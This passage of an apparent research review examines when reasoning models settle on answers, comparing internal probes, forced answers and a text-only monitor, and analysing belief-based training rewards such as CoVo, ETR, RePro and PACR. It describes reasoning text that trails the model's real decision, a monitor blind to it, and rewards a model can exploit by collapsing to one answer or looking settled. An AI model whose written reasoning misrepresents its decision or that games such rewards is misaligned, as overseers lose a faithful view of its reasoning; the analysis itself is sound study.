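*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tests the last possibility. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They used only correct responses in which the model had not yet named the right one. From that token, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. A second probe of the same design identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable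 later, but mostly in the last few tokens before the model wrote it. A probe that scores well at that point may be detecting the word the model is about to write.

This doesn't happen everywhere. When the researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that had access to all of the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. They changed the model, questions, positions and probe all at once, so they could not say which change mattered. The result is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' findings, which also come from MMLU and a probe with that access.

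Reading the activations at the end of the reasoning has a similar problem, because the text may already contain the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose actions and can abstain. Its probe did no better than a text-only classifier through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then jumped to an AUC of 0.976 at the very end. That late score can't show that the model had decided earlier.

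### Easy recall and hard science

Boppana and colleagues used both kinds of measurement and added a third, a monitor that read only the text. This monitor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to predict which option the reasoning model would choose, or reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean clearly toward one. The researchers applied all three to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using 528 questions that mostly call for recall, from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and 157 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

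On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. The researchers measured this gap by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. The difference between the two slopes is near zero when both rise together.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
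| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Forced answers showed the same contrast between the two sets of questions, which suggests that the slow rise on the science questions was not just the result of a poor probe. The researchers had trained the probes only on MMLU, and the probes were less accurate on the science questions.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident but the text doesn't show it. On easy questions, part of this gap between the model's confidence and its text is unavoidable. Before the model has written anything, the monitor has nothing to read, so it can't detect an answer the model has already settled on. The monitor is also told to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which widens the gap further. The MMLU figures are therefore good evidence that the answer was available early, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was performative.

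Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the text changed course, such as backtracking or a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. These responses contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The researchers conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. The difference is consistent with this, but the confident responses still changed course nearly half as often as the others, so some of those moments probably didn't reflect a shift in belief.

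Within a single response, the timing was inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider soon after a large shift in the probe's reading, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in its text before the probe's reading shifted. These patterns also depended heavily on the shift size and window length the researchers chose.

A confident model can still change its answer. In one example, the model had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A method that stopped at 90% would have recorded the wrong answer as the model's decision.

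On average, though, stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence, the model used 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 40% fewer tokens, although the paper's abstract reports a 30% reduction.

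### The sentence that settles the answer

Early answering can also show how much each sentence contributes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence. The importance of a sentence is the change in confidence when it is added:

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

If confidence starts at 0.05 and is 0.08, 0.10, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 after each successive sentence, the third sentence adds 0.75. The researchers call the sentence with the largest gain the *commitment boundary*. But it may not be the sentence that contributed most to reaching the answer. If three sentences carry out a calculation and a fourth states the result, most of the gain may come at the fourth.

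The study covered three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the rise was usually sudden. The timing depended mainly on the model. gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often settled on an answer after 13–23% of the tokens, compared with 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

Scalena and colleagues report that the model mattered more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Scalena and colleagues excluded responses where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This keeps easy questions from being counted as early commitment. But it also removes many of the cases in which a model decides before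 it starts reasoning, so the figures can't show how common those cases are.

The researchers then tested whether text after the boundary still mattered. They took gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard competition problems, changed some of the numbers by up to 5, and forced the model to answer again.

| Numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
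| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the table doesn't fully support Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later text is *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no influence. The comparison is also uneven. When the researchers changed the later text, the model still had the intact solution before it, but when they changed the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary. They also forced an answer immediately, so the model had no chance to correct the wrong numbers.

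Probes could usually find the boundary without any forced answers. Stopping there saved up to 55% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by an amount that varied by task. On a set of logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Words like "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so they don't reliably show whether a model is still deciding.

The researchers use "commitment" to mean the answer the model would give if forced to answer. They caution that the prompt forcing an answer may push the model to commit to one it would otherwise have kept considering. They also note that later text might have uses the test doesn't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

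### Comparing the text with the internal signal

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, asked whether a model's text reaches the answer at the same time as its internal activity does. They used a *logit lens*, which treats activations from inside the network as if they were its final output and converts them into probabilities for the next token. After each reasoning step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their score is the share of steps on which the two checks agree.

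Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the average score was 61.9%. This doesn't establish that models had decided in advance on the other 38.1% of steps, as three invented responses of five steps each illustrate.

| Response | Internal signal for the correct answer | Correct answer in the text so far | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal comes first | no, yes, yes, yes, yes | no, no, no, yes, yes | 60% |
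| Text comes first | no, no, no, yes, yes | no, yes, yes, yes, yes | 60% |
| Wrong answer from the start | no, no, no, no, no | no, no, no, no, no | 100% |

The score is the same whether the text or the internal signal reaches the correct answer first. A model that immediately settles on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one gets a perfect score. The text check may also count the correct option as reached when the model is only listing the choices. On knowledge questions, the text tended to reach the correct answer before the internal signal did.

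The averages ranged from 4.4% for one model on planning puzzles to 91.6% for another on knowledge-heavy exam questions. Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types and classed 58.0% as *confabulated steps*, which they describe as text written after the answer has stabilized. A step counted if the two checks disagreed and the probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.02. The 58.0% is poor evidence of early commitment, because a step could count even when the probability was steadily low, and an estimated 85% of these steps came from responses in which the signal did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text did.

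Only 1.4% of detections fell into a separate category for signals that arrived at least two steps early. That figure understates how common the pattern is, because one early response can contain many confabulated steps. In the 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 44.1% of responses fell into this category. Across models and tasks, the agreement score had almost no correlation (0.05) with a separate measure of early commitment.

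When the study's researchers replaced the text of purely confabulated steps, accuracy hardly changed. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Much of this text was therefore unnecessary for getting the right answer.

### Why the choice of answer changes the curve

Li and colleagues tracked the model's belief in the correct answer, while Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the answer the model eventually gave. The choice matters only when the model's final answer is wrong, because its belief in that answer then ends high while its belief in the correct answer ends low.

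*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives an example using only multiple-choice questions about images that the model got wrong. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead on average. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option had overtaken it, and it stayed ahead until the end. For these responses, an own-answer curve would suggest that the model was becoming surer, while a correct-answer curve would suggest that it was moving away from the right answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also reports that models can commit to wrong answers before stating them. Its signal tracks the answer the model is about to give, whether or not that answer is correct.

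The definition of "settled" also matters. Suppose the correct answer is 8, and the model's forced answers after five successive steps are 8, 6, 8, 6 and 6.

- *Drop the Act* (2026) places commitment at the first correct forced answer, which is step 1.
- *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires every later answer to be correct too, so this model never commits.
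- If every later answer has to match the model's own final answer, it commits at step 4.

The early 8 might be a lucky guess, a placeholder, or an answer the model knew but then abandoned during its reasoning. None of the three definitions distinguishes between these possibilities.

The area over the curve has two versions. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measures accuracy at each cut instead of agreement with the model's own final answer, and treats a high score as a sign that the model needs its reasoning. A model that immediately picks a wrong answer and never changes it would look fully decided from the start on Lanham and colleagues' version, but it can look undecided on the accuracy version because it is not correct at any cut.

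### How early models settle without a reward for it

None of these measurements involved a reward for early or steady belief, so they give a rough baseline. On questions that mainly test recall, models often have the answer before they write anything. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish in 41% of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses and 24% of GPT-OSS 120B's.

In mathematics, models often settle on an answer partway through a solution. *Settle* (2026) sampled solutions to competition problems from two Qwen3 models and looked for the first point after which every forced answer was correct. About 85–88% of solutions had such a point before the end, typically a fifth of the way through. For a Nemotron model, it was typically about a third of the way through. On the same collection of problems, Mo and colleagues found many early answers that models later dropped. The two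 findings are compatible because *Settle* identifies stable answers in hindsight, using the correct answer and the rest of the solution, while someone reading the solution as it unfolds would also see the answers that are later dropped.

On other tasks, models commit to an answer much later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that on arithmetic that requires a procedure, models could often give the right answer immediately, but the answer usually became stable only near the end. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested models trained with outcome rewards and found that, in nearly all the models and training runs, the probability of the final answer rose as the model read more of its own reasoning. This is evidence against a general habit of deciding at the start, although an average over many questions could hide some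 that the model decided immediately.

Early commitment is therefore already common on some tasks, so GRPO would have examples of it to reinforce. But GRPO compares several responses to the *same* question, and most of these figures describe differences between questions or models. If a model always settles at about the same point on a given question, its responses will earn similar rewards for settling early, leaving GRPO little to reinforce. Scalena and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b solved the same competition problem several times, it tended to make the same temporary guesses at similar points, which suggests that timing may be fairly consistent.

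## Rewards for early and steady belief

The first premise is that some process rewards are higher when a model fixes its answer early. CoVo is the clearest candidate, and its formulas are enough to check this. Zhang and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, as a way to train models on questions without an answer key. The reward is computed entirely from the probabilities of the model being trained. This also makes scoring quick, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. Scoring one response took about 4.5 seconds.

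### How CoVo scores a response

For each training question, the model writes 16 responses, which may end in several different answers. CoVo splits a response into *T* steps, at line breaks for example, and examines the model's *state* before each step. State 0 is the question alone, state 1 adds the first step, and the last state contains everything except the final step. At each state, CoVo measures a distance to every answer that any of the 16 responses gave:

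*d*(*s*ᵢ, *y*) = −(1 / |*y*|) Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *s*ᵢ, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *s*ᵢ is the state, *y* is an answer of |*y*| tokens, and *p* is the probability of each token if the model has to give that answer immediately. A small distance means the model would readily give that answer. This measure is close to early answering, except that the model doesn't have to write anything.

The distances form the *distance matrix*, which has a row for each state and a column for each answer. The matrix below is an invented example for a four-step response to the question about the 12 pens. The final answer in this response is 8, and the final answers in other responses were 6 and 24.

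| State | Distance to 8 (own answer) | Distance to 6 | Distance to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

*Consistency* is the share of states at which the response's own answer is the closest. Here those are states 1 and 3, so consistency is 2/4 = 0.5. *Volatility* is the index of the last state at which the response's own answer is not the closest, divided by *T*. Here that is state 2, so volatility is also 2/4 = 0.5. If there is no such state, volatility is 0.

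CoVo's reward has two versions. The linear one is consistency minus volatility, averaged over all the responses that give the same answer. The response above would contribute 0 to that average.

### What ten states are worth

The next table applies the linear formula to single responses with ten states.

| States at which the model favors its final answer | Consistency | Volatility | Linear score |
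|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| From the second on | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| From the fifth on | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| From the seventh on | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| All except the second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All except the seventh | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The first state is the question alone, so a response gets the full score only if the model favored its answer before any reasoning. Missing that first state lowers the score by only 0.1, because the numbering starts at 0 and volatility stays at 0. Each further state of delay lowers it by another 0.2.

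A late doubt lowers the score more than an early one. A model that favors its answer throughout, except at the seventh state, where it prefers another, scores 0.3. A model that doesn't favor its answer until the fifth state gets the same score. If the doubt comes at the second state instead, the score is 0.8.

As with any reward based on own-answer belief alone, a wrong answer that the model favors from start to finish also scores 1.

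But *favoring* an answer is weaker than early commitment as defined earlier, which requires high belief. CoVo only checks which answer is closest, so a distance of 0.70 against 0.71 counts as much as 0.01 against 5. A model that slightly favored its answer at every state, and became confident only in the last step, would get the maximum score. The closest answer also isn't always the most probable, because the distance is averaged per token. A single-token answer with probability 0.5 has a distance of 0.69. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95 has a total probability of 0.27 but a distance of 0.44, so CoVo treats it as the favorite.

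The formula doesn't use the words of a response. A response can say "wait" and check its work without lowering its score, as long as no rival answer becomes the closest. Zhang and colleagues print a response to a geometry problem that shows what might lower the score. The problem gives three corners of a parallelogram and asks for *x* + *y* at the fourth corner, where *x* must be greater than 7. The response first reaches the corner (6, −1), rejects it because 6 isn't greater than 7, then tries another method and arrives at (8, 9), which gives the correct answer, 17. Along the way, the model may well have favored 6 − 1 = 5. If another response to the same problem had ended in 5, this detour would have lowered the score, even though it was part of finding and fixing the mistake. If no response had ended in 5, the matrix would have had no column for it, and favoring 5 would not have lowered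 the score.

### One reward for each answer

CoVo gives every response with the same final answer the same reward, which limits how directly it can select for early decisions. Suppose that three responses end in A and one in B, and that A is the closest answer at the first state, which is the same for all four because it contains only the question. Two of the A responses favor A at all ten states and score 1. The third stops favoring A after the first state, favors it again from the seventh on, and scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The B response favors B from the seventh state on and scores −0.1. CoVo then gives each A response the group's average, 0.67, and the B response −0.1.

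Belief wavered for half of the third A response, but that response gets the same reward as the two in which belief stayed steady. So the linear reward can't make a model prefer responses that settle on an answer early over those that settle on the same answer late. The reward varies only with the answer, and it tends to be higher for the one the model already preferred on reading the question. A response that overturns this first preference can score at most 0.9 in this example.

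This could still lead to earlier decisions indirectly. If training keeps reinforcing the answers the model first preferred, those preferences may grow stronger, and later responses may then favor them at more states. This is an inference from the formula, but a theoretical result by Zhang and colleagues suggests something similar. Under assumptions that include a reward that rarely scores wrong answers highly, they bound the time training needs to reach a given improvement. The bound is shorter when the model initially gives the well-scored answer a higher probability. They take this to mean that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities a model already has.

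### The vector reward

The linear score is sensitive to outliers, since one response with unusually high volatility can drag down its whole group. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second version, which represents each response as an arrow. The arrow's length is the response's consistency *C*, and its angle, in radians, is the volatility *V*:

**v** = *C* · (cos *V*, sin *V*)

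The reward is the length of the sum of the group's arrows, divided by the number of responses in the group. For two responses, the squared length of the sum is

(*C*₁ cos *V*₁ + *C*₂ cos *V*₂)² + (*C*₁ sin *V*₁ + *C*₂ sin *V*₂)²

= *C*₁² + *C*₂² + 2*C*₁*C*₂(cos *V*₁ cos *V*₂ + sin *V*₁ sin *V*₂)

The last bracket equals cos(*V*₁ − *V*₂), so the reward is

*r* = ½ √(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + 2*C*₁*C*₂ cos(*V*₁ − *V*₂))

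The reward uses only the difference between the two volatilities, so if both responses settle equally late, the reward is the average of their consistencies, however late that is. The table shows two responses with a consistency of 0.4 each.

| Volatilities | Linear reward | Vector reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.400 |

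Between the second row and the third, one response becomes more volatile and the vector reward rises. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the vector reward responds to both features in the same direction as the linear one. Appendix B of the paper derives the same dependence on differences for groups of any size. The argument there that higher volatility lowers the reward assumes that a response whose volatility grows is moving well away from the rest of its group. This covers a single response that becomes less stable than the others, but not a stable response that becomes as unstable as the others, or a whole group that is equally unstable.

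Volatility can never matter much in this version. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the arrows all point within one radian (about 57 degrees) of each other, and the length of their sum is always at least cos(½), or 88%, of their combined length. The vector reward is therefore always within about 12% of the group's average consistency. If a group has only one response, the reward is exactly that response's consistency.

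Favoring an answer earlier still increases the reward. An answer favored at all ten states receives 1, and one favored only from the seventh state onward receives 0.4. But the penalty for late doubts nearly disappears. A lone response that favors its answer at every state except the seventh receives 0.9 from the vector reward, compared with 0.3 from the linear one.

The first premise therefore holds in a limited sense for both versions of CoVo. They give higher rewards to answers that the model favors early, but that early preference need not be strong, and the reward goes to every response that gives the favored answer.

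### Correct answers really do look different

The reward makes little sense unless early favoring is related to being right. Zhang and colleagues measured both features on responses to four sets of questions and found large gaps between correct and incorrect responses.

| Questions | Consistency, correct | Consistency, incorrect | Volatility, correct | Volatility, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
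| MMLU | 0.818 | 0.236 | 0.310 | 0.822 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.889 | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.761 |

On MATH-500, a set of high school competition problems, average volatility was 0.271 for correct responses and 0.821 for incorrect ones. On graduate-level science questions, the averages were 0.386 and 0.867. The MMLU averages would give a linear score of about 0.51 for a correct response and −0.59 for an incorrect one.

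This is good evidence that the features can help tell right answers from wrong ones. But the analysis focuses on questions where a model's responses disagree, because CoVo has nothing to compare when they all give the same answer. It therefore provides little evidence about questions on which a model makes the same confident mistake every time. The figures also measure whether answers were correct, which is separate from Gai and colleagues' finding that early commitment goes with more flawed reasoning.

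### Training results

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics questions with the answers removed. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. Reinforce++ is the reinforcement learning algorithm that CoVo also uses, shown here with an ordinary outcome reward. Majority voting rewards the most common answer among a model's responses.

| Model | Untrained | Reinforce++ with known answers | Majority voting | CoVo |
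|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.0% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

CoVo clearly improved the models without using any labels. The claim that it sometimes beats training with known answers is weaker, because its results on the 500-question test differ from the other trained models' by only one to three questions, or 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA and the science questions, its accuracy was within one point of Reinforce++'s in most cases and never more than 0.5 points higher.

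The full reward also contains a *curiosity bonus*, which pays the model for steps it considered unlikely. Zhang and colleagues added it because models tend to produce more uniform responses as training goes on, and CoVo needs different answers to compare. A penalty keeps a few very improbable tokens from dominating the bonus. (The printed algorithm leaves out a minus sign and would reward *predictable* steps, but the formula in the main text matches the stated purpose.)

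When the researchers removed parts of the reward, MATH-500 accuracy changed as follows.

| Reward | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector and curiosity | 51.2% | 68.2% |
| Linear and curiosity | 51.0% | 67.8% |
| Vector only | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| Linear only | 50.8% | 66.4% |
| Curiosity only | 46.2% | 61.8% |

Curiosity alone left both models worse than before training, so the gains came from the belief-based part. Adding curiosity to the vector reward helped Qwen2.5-3B slightly on all seven sets of questions and Llama3.2-3B on four. The comparison doesn't include consistency without volatility. But the vector reward is close to plain consistency, and it did at least as well on these problems as the linear reward, which penalizes volatility in full. So most of the useful signal may come from consistency, though the differences are too small to be sure.

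The paper contains no measurement of early answering before and after CoVo training, so it doesn't show whether the trained models settle on their answers earlier than they used to, or whether their reasoning has less influence on those answers. Benchmark accuracy can't show this, because it would look the same whether a model had become better at reasoning or just more likely to keep first guesses that were often right.

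### The defense of CoVo

Zhang and colleagues give two further reasons to expect that CoVo improves reasoning. One is that an outcome reward can reinforce a wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer, while CoVo also evaluates the intermediate states. This is true, but CoVo measures the model's belief about the answer in those states, so a string of invalid steps gets the full reward if the model favors the same answer throughout.

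The curiosity bonus doesn't close this gap, because it rewards unlikely words whether or not they could have changed the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-3B's responses to mathematics problems were more varied in wording with CoVo than with GRPO. Their overlap, where higher means more alike, was 0.789 with CoVo and 0.920 with GRPO, compared with 0.688 for the untrained model. But a model can reach the same early preference through many different wordings.

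The other reason to reward early, steady belief is to avoid collapse. A model can exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every question, because its answers then always match. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that rewarding the most common answer drives its probability toward 1 even when it is wrong. In their training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, CoVo's reward stayed accurate and was more stable than rewards based on majority voting. They also argue that a completely wrong answer should earn little reward, because the states leading up to it will usually favor a different answer.

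That protection works only while the model's beliefs and its final answers disagree. If the model starts to write 0 but its states still favor 8, consistency is low and CoVo discourages the change. Once the model favors 0 from the question alone, a response that gives 0 immediately has only one state, and that state favors 0, so its consistency is a full 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn in *Co-rewarding* that methods using rewards without labels often collapse because a single source of feedback can create a "self-consistent illusion". This is a general warning, not a test of CoVo, whose published runs showed no such collapse.

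### The Entropy Trend Reward

Other rewards for steady belief treat an early decision differently. In *ETR*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten reasoning without penalizing length directly. They noticed that responses tended to be shorter when uncertainty fell over time, so they designed the Entropy Trend Reward to encourage falling uncertainty.

The reward tracks the entropy *H*ₜ, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for the next token after each step *t*. Simply rewarding the total fall in entropy would make the path irrelevant, because only the first and last values would count. Xiong and colleagues instead keep a running trend *S*ₜ, which starts at *S*₁ = 0, and add up its values:

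*S*ₜ = 0.9 *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*H*ₜ₋₁ − *H*ₜ)

*R* = *S*₂ + *S*₃ + … + *S*_T

Each fall in entropy keeps contributing at later steps, so early falls count for more. In a ten-step response, a fall at the second step is worth about six times as much as the same fall at the last. Rearranging the sum gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

*R* = Σₜ 0.9^(*T*−*t*) (*H*₁ − *H*ₜ)

At every step after the first, the reward depends on how far entropy has dropped below its *starting* level. Here are four invented responses of five steps each.

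| Response | Entropy after each step | Trend reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early fall | 2.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.16 |
| Early fall with a detour | 2.0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.35 |
| Late fall | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Low from the start | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

A detour lowers the reward, but the model regains most of it if entropy falls again afterward. The main contrast with CoVo is in the last row, where a response with low entropy from the first step earns no trend reward. A model could still decide on its answer before it starts writing and earn the full trend reward, if its wording became more predictable as it went on. This is possible because next-token entropy measures uncertainty about the next *words*, and even when the answer is fixed, the first words of a sentence may be hard to predict.

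By the table's arithmetic, the formula also rewards some padding after an early fall in entropy. The trend stays positive for a while after the fall, and every extra step adds it to the total again. In the first row, the total would have been only 1.5 if the model had stopped after the second step. The effect on length is therefore less simple than Xiong and colleagues suggest. They argue that the reward discourages further steps once a model is confident because those steps bring no further fall in entropy.

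Responses became much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from an average of about 8,500 tokens to 2,800, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 68.0%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from finishing within the limit of 16,384 tokens, which the original model reached in one of the printed examples.

The trend reward applies only to correct answers, and every wrong answer gets −1. Unlike CoVo, it gives no reward for holding a wrong answer firmly. The pressure among correct answers can still be strong, because the trend term enters the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and that division can magnify small differences in trend.

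When Xiong and colleagues rewarded the entropy trend alone, without requiring correct answers, responses to MATH-500 problems shrank from about 4,200 tokens to 700. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.6% on MATH-500 and from 43.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, leaving both scores below the untrained model's. It rose from 24.2% to 29.8% on the graduate-level science questions. A model can therefore learn to look more settled while getting worse at mathematics. The study didn't test whether the remaining text still influenced the answers, so it doesn't show that the model chose them first.

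With the correctness requirement, entropy fell more steadily after training than before, as intended, and the models kept some of their self-checking. For example, one trained model was given a problem about finding the side length of an octagon with the same perimeter as a given hexagon. It calculated 12 cm and checked the result more than once before answering. It used 667 tokens, compared with 5,140 for the original model.

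### RePro

RePro, short for Rectifying Process-level Reward, tracks the model's belief in the *known correct answer*. In *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare reasoning to an optimization procedure in which each step should bring the model closer to the solution. They measure progress by the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens, which is CoVo's distance with the sign reversed. Like PACR, RePro rewards growing belief in the correct answer.

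RePro combines two scores. The *magnitude* score captures intensity, or how much the belief has grown since the bare question. The formula as printed gives values between 1 and 2 that *fall* as belief grows, which contradicts the paper's description. Reversing one sign produces the described behavior:

magnitude = 1 − tanh(*J*ₜ / *J*₀)

Here *J*ₜ is the average log probability at the current point, and *J*₀ is its value for the question alone. Both are negative, so their ratio shrinks toward zero as the model becomes sure of the correct answer. The score is 0.24 if belief hasn't changed and approaches 1 as belief approaches certainty. A model that was nearly sure at the start gets little credit unless it becomes even surer.

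The *stability* score measures how often belief is higher at the later of two points in the reasoning, across every pair of points. It is 1 if belief always rises, 0 if it always falls, and ½ if it never changes. With five points and beliefs of 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 90%, belief is higher at the later point in nine of the ten pairs, so the score is 0.9. The score is lower when belief takes longer to recover from a drop. With beliefs of 10%, 60%, 20%, 30% and 90%, belief falls in two pairs, so the score is 0.8.

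Despite its name, the stability score favors a belief that keeps rising over one that settles early. If belief jumps after the first of ten points and then stays constant, nine pairs of points show a rise, the other 36 are ties, and stability is only 0.6. A belief that rises slowly throughout scores 1. CoVo would give its highest reward to a belief that never changed, which is close to the worst case for RePro.

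RePro rewards each passage based on the change in the combined score since the previous checkpoint. A passage that leads into a detour therefore loses reward, and one that leads out of it gains reward. Liu and colleagues normalize these rewards separately from the outcome reward and add them with a weight of 0.1.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 36.0% on AIME 2024 with GRPO and RePro, compared with 32.9% with GRPO alone, averaged over 16 runs. The gains were slightly larger when stability had less weight, so growth in belief may matter more than smoothness. With RePro, the model also used fewer tokens and backtracked less in its text.

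Liu and colleagues count less backtracking as an improvement because they regard backtracking as a typical sign of ineffective reasoning, but an example from their paper suggests some caution. The problem gives two equations with logarithms in different bases and asks for *xy*. The passage where the model recalls the change of base formula gets the lowest reward, −0.217. The formula is useful here because it shows that the two logarithms are reciprocals, and multiplying the equations then gives 4*xy* = 100 and *xy* = 25. The reward was low because recalling the formula didn't raise the model's belief in 25 at that moment.

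## Rewards for growing belief in the correct answer

Some methods reward each rise in the model's belief, however high or low that belief is. PACR (Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward) is the clearest example. Like RePro, it tracks belief in the known correct answer, so a model earns no reward for becoming more confident in a wrong one.

### PACR's two versions

Yoon and colleagues split each response into steps at line breaks and sentence ends. After step *k* they compute ℓₖ, the log probability of the correct answer. The *gain* of the step is

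*C*ₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁

where ℓ₀ is the value for the question alone. A gain of 1.39 means that the step made the correct answer four times as probable. If the step made it less probable, the gain is negative.

*Sparse-PACR* scores a response by the fraction of its steps that raise belief in the correct answer. If six of eight steps do, the score is 0.75. This score has a weight of 0.1 and the outcome reward a weight of 0.9, so a correct response always earns more than a wrong one.

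*Dense-PACR* uses the size of the gains. Each step receives its own gain plus later ones, shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

*G*ₖ = *C*ₖ + γ*C*ₖ₊₁ + γ²*C*ₖ₊₂ + …

A formula that helps only two steps later therefore still gets credit. The researchers sample eight responses per question and compare their sums at each step number, rescaling them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A response that has already ended counts as 0. They then add 0.1 times the rescaled sum to 0.9 times the outcome advantage.

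### Does an early rise earn more?

Without discounting (γ = 1), the gains *telescope*, which means that everything between the two ends cancels:

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + … + (ℓ_T − ℓ_T₋₁) = ℓ_T − ℓ₀

A response that raises the model's belief in the correct answer from 12% to 99% earns log(0.99/0.12) = 2.11, regardless of how belief changes in between. One that raises it from 90% to 98% earns 0.09. A response earns nothing for belief the model held before the first step, whereas CoVo gives its highest reward to an answer the model favored from the start.

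In GRPO, all responses to a question share the same initial belief in the correct answer, ℓ₀, which cancels when the algorithm compares them. The comparison then depends only on the final belief, so the undiscounted total reward neither favors nor discourages early commitment.

Discounting does favor early jumps. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 4 at step one is worth 4 from the start of the response, and the same gain at step four is worth 4 × 0.9³ = 2.92. How strongly PACR favors them is unclear, because Yoon and colleagues report no value for γ. (The 0.9 in their training details is the weight on the outcome.)

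The rescaling can magnify the preference. Suppose a group has two responses, each reaching the same final belief through a single gain of 4, and γ is 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump, discounted sum | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late jump, discounted sum | 2.92 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Early jump, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late jump, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

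The two responses diverge at step 1, where the one whose belief jumps early gets the whole bonus. The one whose belief rises late gets more at later steps, but that mainly teaches the model how to continue after a slow start. In a real group, a third response with falling belief would often set the zero point, which would narrow the gap between these two at step 1.

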